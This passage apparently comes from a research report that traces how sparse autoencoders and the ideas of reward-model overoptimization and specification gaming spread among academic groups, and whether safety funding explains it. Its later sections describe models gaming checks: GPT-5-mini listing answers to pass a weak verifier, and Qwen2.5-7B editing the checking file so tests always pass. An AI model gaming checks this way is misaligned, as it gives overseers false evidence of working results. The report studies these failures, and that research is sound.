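Two groups have used sparse autoencoders to adjust recommendations. Ahmadov and Mansoury, at Delft University of Technology, tried to make a recommender show less popular items more often. They created artificial users who liked only the most popular tenth of items and others who liked only the least popular tenth, then compared how strongly each feature responded to the two groups. Turning down the features linked to popular items and turning up those linked to unpopular ones spread recommendations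 more evenly, with little loss of accuracy. Spišák and colleagues, who work at two Czech universities and the recommendation company Recombee, turned features into controls that a user could adjust, such as one for love stories and another for the films of David Lynch. They also found that the method suited some types of recommender better than others, and called an earlier study's conclusions too optimistic.

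Because these experiments can take little time and money, a single paper reporting one is only weak evidence of the method's value. Training the Delft autoencoders took less than 45 minutes per dataset, and Movva and colleagues' full analysis of the congressional speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

### Eight papers and their funding

The table illustrates the procedure by applying it to eight papers from 2025 and 2026 with university authors, selected by hand to cover different fields and kinds of use. A selection like this can't show what share of users have safety funding. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026), the only paper in the table not mentioned earlier, tested sparse autoencoders on EEG models at Oxford.

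The steps of use follow the four-step scale. The ties are based only on what the papers state, not on a search of grant lists or CVs, so no group can be labelled "none found". A dash means that funding information is missing.

| Paper | Universities | Step of use | Works cited for the method | Funders acknowledged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Cornell; UC Berkeley | Uses, extends, tests | Makhzani and Frey; Bricken; Cunningham; Gao | NSF, several companies and foundations, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy | Direct |
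| Peng and colleagues | Cornell; UC Berkeley | Tests | Coates and Ng; Makhzani and Frey; Bricken; Cunningham | None listed | Direct, from the paper above |
| Cao, Li and Zhu | Oxford | Uses, tests | Bricken; Cunningham; Gao; Templeton | None listed | Undetermined |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury | Delft | Uses, extends | Ng; Bricken; Gao | None listed | Undetermined |
| Spišák and colleagues | Charles University; Czech Technical University | Uses, extends, tests | Makhzani and Frey; Bricken; Cunningham; Gao; Templeton | – | Undetermined |
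| Tolooshams and colleagues | Alberta; Caltech | Extends | Older work on sparse coding | Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Undetermined |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | Luxembourg | Tests | Bricken; Cunningham; a 2018 precedent | – | Undetermined |
| Shi and colleagues | Cambridge; New South Wales; Sydney | Mentions | Olshausen and Field; Bricken; Cunningham | – | Undetermined |

The social science paper has ties to safety funders, although its subject matter (headlines and speeches) and its publication at a general machine learning conference suggest independent uptake. Its funding statement lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy among the supporters of one author, Emma Pierson. Her group therefore has a direct tie, even if those grants were for other projects. Two other professors on the paper, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg, list no safety funder, so their groups have only an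 indirect tie, through her.

A database search could easily have missed this funding tie. The US government's public record of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* lists the NSF as the only sponsor, under an award number that does not appear in the paper's funding statement. The 2026 paper by the same five researchers has no funding statement, so a coder who read only that paper would also miss the tie. The two papers don't count as separate adopters because they have the same authors.

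Shi and colleagues' survey discusses sparse autoencoders at length but only reviews other people's work, so it counts as a mention. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey counts as a test because it also reanalyzes published results to find out why studies disagree. A second coder might well put both surveys in the same class.

The citations are easier to interpret than the funding. At least seven of the eight papers cite Anthropic's 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, so a search for papers citing it would have found nearly all of them, even though some credit the invention to someone else.

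### Doubts about the method

Peng and colleagues summarize two large comparisons from early 2025 that gave weak results for sparse autoencoders while their use was spreading. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's activity directly, even with little data or wrong labels. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including simply asking a language model, detected the concepts better. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept.

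Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by announcing that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Two of the announcement's signatories, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on the comparison with 113 tasks. So had Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a safety funder. That comparison therefore came from people close to alignment research. The second came from language researchers at Stanford, and their funding would need to be checked before counting it as an independent test.

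Some members of the DeepMind team continued to work with sparse autoencoders after its decision. In December 2025 Nanda and another signatory, Lewis Smith, co-wrote a paper with Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) on analyzing data with the method. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a toolkit and uses it to find differences between chatbots' answers, such as how often they include disclaimers about the chatbots' own reliability.

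#### Random baselines and missed examples

A more basic doubt is whether the features reflect anything the model has learned. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result for autoencoders trained on language models with randomized weights. A high interpretability score can therefore come from patterns in the text or from the way the evaluation works.

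The same problem has appeared in biology. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) compared trained features with random directions. The random directions matched terms from two standard biological databases at least as often as the trained features did, and fewer than 5% of the features reappeared when the autoencoder was retrained. A share such as Kendiukhov's 29% to 59% is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline. But the paper found that changing some features had effects that depended on how active a gene was, so the features had some use.

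Tian and colleagues tested whether features miss examples they should respond to. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. But the researchers had already excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled, mainly rare ones and ones that didn't respond reliably to shortened texts. The problem was also worse in wider autoencoders, which matters because developers of the method have kept adding features.

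#### Tests by users in other fields

In the Oxford study, Cao, Li and Zhu found a flaw in a common way of naming features. Researchers often remove a concept from the input, and if a feature's activity changes, they name the feature after that concept. Cao, Li and Zhu removed alpha waves (8 to 12 Hz) from EEG recordings and, as a control, removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha waves changed the features' activity 7.33 times as much as the control did, on average. But alpha waves are stronger, so removing them also distorts the recording more. When they weakened the larger edit until both distorted the recording equally, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations the control had the larger effect.

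Much of the apparent response to alpha waves therefore came from the size of the edit. The test recordings in the three datasets came from only 2, 4 and 15 people, and nobody has yet measured how large the effect is in language models. Independent users can still contribute tests of this kind, because researchers can measure exactly how much an edit changes a brain recording, which they can't do with a sentence.

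In genomics, *LAMBDA* tested a feature that the creators of the DNA model Evo 2 had linked to prophages, viral genes inside bacterial DNA. The feature worked well in some genomes and poorly in others. It averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same model.

#### The survey and the defense

In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language research. They argue that much of the disagreement comes from confusing four kinds of success: recovering real structure, describing a feature accurately, identifying what the model itself computes, and being useful for a task. For example, a feature can help someone control a model even if the model never used it before the intervention.

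They also found that many comparisons are less clear than they seem. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple direction calculated from the model's activity scored 84.5, while the version based on a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only cause of the gap. Comparisons can also overstate the autoencoders' advantage. Some of their positive results on classification shrink when the competing method gets an equally good way of combining information from all the words in a text.

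Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by distinguishing two kinds of task. In the tests with weak results, researchers chose a concept in advance and tried to detect it or make a model express it. In the more successful uses, they looked for concepts they could not have named beforehand. This difference makes sense. An autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the model's original activity, so a classifier trained on the original has an advantage. In discovery, an unreliable feature does less harm because researchers can check the concept it suggests directly against the data.

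The genomics result fits this account because finding prophages is a task with a known target. The single-cell result fits less well, because cataloging what a cell model has learned is a form of discovery, yet random directions matched known biology just as well. The defense is strongest where researchers test each discovery on new data and compare the results with a version without an autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did. However, the defense comes from the researchers who produced one of its two main examples, and one of those researchers has safety funding, so a similar result from an independent group would add a lot.

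It is unclear whether groups without ties to safety funding have joined the debate. The Oxford study is a good candidate, because it names no funder and was written by engineers who work on brain recordings, but confirming this would require checking their grants and CVs. Other users may not know about the doubts, since neither of the two recommendation papers, both from January 2026, cites either of the large comparisons from early 2025.

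## The spread of reward-model overoptimization and specification gaming

Researchers who use the ideas of reward-model overoptimization and specification gaming are harder to find than those who use sparse autoencoders. Papers on these two problems use about ten different names for them, while nearly every paper that uses a sparse autoencoder calls it that. The researchers' motives are also harder to judge, because companies that train language models run into both problems in their daily work.

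### The gold-model experiment

Researchers had often seen a model's answers get worse while its reward kept rising, but measuring this properly would have taken a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one the gold model scored higher as the better answer. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

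They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. They compared the new answers with the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

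If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The original model's average score is zero. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. Both α and β depend on the proxy. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

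| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a gold score barely higher than choosing from four, although the winner's proxy score is much higher.

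In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20. Reducing β to 0.35 moves it to about 41, so a slightly better reward model lets developers train much further before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank steadily as the proxies got larger, while α stayed almost the same in reinforcement learning.

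Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. But the experiment used a gold model in place of human raters. People sometimes prefer answers that only look good, and the experiment can't capture the harm from optimizing for those mistakes. Gao and colleagues asked for tests in other settings, which gave outside groups an obvious way to take up the idea.

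### Where specification gaming came from

People who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures had long told each other stories about specification gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected first-hand accounts of surprising results, including programs that subverted their designers' intentions. Goodhart's law came from economics, and reinforcement learning theorists had studied "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward.

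*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brings these ideas together under the name "reward hacking". Its main example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, and so closes its eyes. It also describes an evolved circuit that was meant to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The paper argues that these failures have general causes, such as goals that an agent can only partly observe. If so, researchers should study those causes rather than leave designers to fix faulty rewards one at a time.

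In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna published a list of 30 examples of specification gaming, many of them from earlier lists. The list had grown to about 60 by the time *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described the problem for DeepMind. In one example, from a 2017 robotics paper, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues point out that developers of learning algorithms may see such a trick as a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm optimizes well.

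Alignment researchers therefore contributed the idea of a general problem, not its first examples. A suitable definition for counting papers would be "The researchers measure, explain or try to prevent the gaming of objectives as a general problem." This excludes a robotics paper that reports one odd trick and fixes it. For overoptimization, the definition could be "The researchers measure, explain or try to limit the loss of true quality when a system is optimized against learned human preferences." Gao and colleagues describe overoptimization as a special case of specification gaming, so a paper that fits both definitions should count only once in a combined total.

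In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalized the general problem. They call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if an agent may choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant, meaning it gives the same reward for everything. Almost any useful proxy can therefore be gamed in principle, though the theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

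### Follow-up work on reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score and tested a remedy. They trained several reward models instead of one, because an answer that exploits a mistake in one model may score badly with the others. One version subtracts a penalty when the models' scores differ. In a test where 25% of the training labels were wrong, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when training used their average, but about 20% with the penalty.

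*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall again. It also found that one reward model with several outputs worked about as well as several separate models. Navaie's pilot study could not detect later checks like these two papers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. Quality still rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With loose limits on that movement, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data.

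The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for a particular formula. A definition of overoptimization that required a reward model would exclude this paper, so a coder should record it as an extension.

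Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up a question that the original experiment had left open: how the result depends on the amount of preference data. They proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. If p = 1, then 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. With 300,000 comparisons, the second term is about 13, so a KL divergence above 13 can't raise the limit and may make the answers worse.

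The proof makes the big simplification that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. As the theory predicts, the best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, however, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels contained random errors.

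Other researchers have studied the same problem in particular systems. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) deals with image generators whose pictures get worse as their reward rises.

### Follow-up work on reasoning and coding models

Many newer models learn from a program that checks each answer rather than from a reward model. This works well for mathematics and code, but a model can still earn the reward by exploiting gaps in the check.

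Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested for specification gaming with logic puzzles about trains. The model sees trains going east or west and has to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models just listed the trains that went east, and a simple checker accepted the list. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't.

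GPT-5-mini never used this shortcut at its lowest reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort. The older GPT-4 models never did. To test whether the checker was the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with different checkers. The model with the simple checker learned the shortcut, while the one whose checker renamed the trains did not. This is strong evidence that the simple checker caused the model to learn the shortcut, although it comes from only one type of puzzle.

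*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which a model must combine numbers to reach a target number. The model can also edit the file that checks its answer, so it can cheat by making the check always pass. The researchers know the correct result, so they can measure cheating exactly.

Only two of the eight models tested learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The other models were then given prior training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them without being told to. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of problems. When the cheating examples were removed beforehand, its cheating stayed near zero. Cheating also carried over to another coding test, where the share of this model's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%.

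Four months after *Countdown-Code* appeared, other researchers used its test to compare training methods in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). Anyone measuring uptake should therefore also search the papers that cite *Countdown-Code*.

### One problem under many names

Searching for a single term would miss many of these papers. For example, "specification gaming" does not appear in the title or abstract of the original overoptimization experiment or of the papers by Skalse et al., Rafailov et al., Helff et al., Khalifa et al. and Aouad et al. A search for "reward hacking" finds five of these six papers, missing only the original experiment. A search for "overoptimization" finds three, and would also miss any paper that uses only the spelling "over-optimization" or "overoptimisation".

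Reward hacking has many other names. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses "reward gaming". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a faulty reward, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that produces the reward. It mentions "reward corruption" as another name for the whole problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses "shortcut hacking", and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies "verifier false positives".

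The paper by Skalse and colleagues has "reward hacking" in its arXiv title, but the NeurIPS version is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Coste and colleagues cite it by the NeurIPS title, and Helff and colleagues by the arXiv one. If a citation database treats the two versions as separate works, each entry will undercount the paper's users.

The results of a citation search also depend on which work it starts from. The table shows which of four possible founding works appear in the reference lists of four later papers.

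| Founding work | Coste and colleagues | Helff and colleagues | Khalifa and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Skalse and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A search that starts from only the best-known founding work finds just one of the four papers. It makes sense to start from all four works and every name, then classify a paper as overoptimization if its objective comes from learned preferences, and as specification gaming otherwise.

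### Nine papers and their funding

The next table lists nine papers from 2022 to 2026, selected by hand to include theory, ensembles, direct preference methods, and reasoning and coding models, plus one paper that applies criminology. The selection and labels have the same limits as in the table on sparse autoencoders, and a dash again means funding information is missing.

| Paper | Idea | Step of use | Funders acknowledged | Tie |
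|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Specification gaming | Extends | – | Undetermined |
| Coste and colleagues | Overoptimization | Uses, extends, tests | – | Undetermined |
| *Scalable Ensembling* | Overoptimization | Uses, extends, tests | – | Undetermined |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Overoptimization | Extends, tests | NSF, US Air Force and Navy research offices, CAIS, EA Ventures, Bosch, Open Philanthropy | Direct |
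| Helff and colleagues | Specification gaming | Uses, extends | German and EU public funders, a laboratory funded by the AI company Aleph Alpha, OpenAI | Undetermined |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Specification gaming | Uses, extends | None in the main text | Undetermined |
| *Right in the Right Way* | Specification gaming | Uses | – | Undetermined |
| Aouad and colleagues | Overoptimization | Extends, tests | None in the main text | Undetermined |
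| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) | Specification gaming | Uses | – | Undetermined |

Only one paper has a confirmed tie to safety funding, which came from Open Philanthropy. Its authors are from Stanford, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin, and a coder would still have to find out which of these groups received the money.

The most likely group without ties to safety funders is the one at the Technical University of Darmstadt that led *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The paper acknowledges about ten sources of support, including a project on the design of high-speed industrial tools. Since it lists even such distant grants, it would probably have listed a safety grant too. OpenAI contributed research credits, which are not a tie to a safety funder. The next step would be to check grant lists and the researchers' CVs.

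The two earliest papers in the table share an author, David Krueger, who was at Cambridge when the first one appeared, so they may represent one adopting group rather than two. Amodei and colleagues also thank Krueger for detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he was close to the idea's origin. *Concrete Problems* also had safety funding, through a Future of Life Institute grant that supported Paul Christiano, one of its authors.

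### Does industry need explain the interest?

Academic groups may study reward-model overoptimization and specification gaming mainly because these problems make companies' products worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the subject, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue".

The two papers on reasoning and coding models fit this explanation best. Khalifa and colleagues modeled their test on cheating reported from companies' own training runs, and Khalifa has since moved to NVIDIA. Helff and colleagues tested commercial models, and one of the researchers now works at Meta. Both papers followed the industry's shift to training with automatic checks. But commercial need doesn't rule out an interest in alignment. Both papers describe the problem as misalignment, and Khalifa and colleagues say their work is meant for defensive alignment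 research.

The MIT paper is harder to classify. Any chatbot developer must decide how far to train on a given amount of preference data, but its authors also cite work on catastrophic outcomes from more capable agents. The paper on direct preference methods is relevant to that decision too, because companies use these methods to save computing power. But its authors had safety funding, so either the commercial use or the funding could explain the paper.

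Industry need is a weaker explanation for the theory by Skalse and colleagues. It appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and its main result gives a reason to expect trouble rather than a method developers could use. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* also has little to do with building products. It uses theories of human crime to predict when models will cheat, though companies had already made this problem familiar by then.

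Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that most work on reward hacking was still theoretical, and they expected the problem to become more common as systems grew more complex. Companies now face it every day. The prediction came before the problem was common, which counts in favor of the idea whatever the later adopters' motives were. However, three of the six authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI, so the idea was never confined to researchers outside industry.

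Comparing these ideas with commercially neutral ones and tracking them over time would help to separate the explanations. If industry need drives most of the interest, academic work on reward models should decline as companies rely more on automatic checks, and work on gaming those checks should grow. The papers in the table roughly follow this pattern, but only because the selection included recent work on reasoning and coding models. A full count by year, limited to untied groups, could test the prediction properly.
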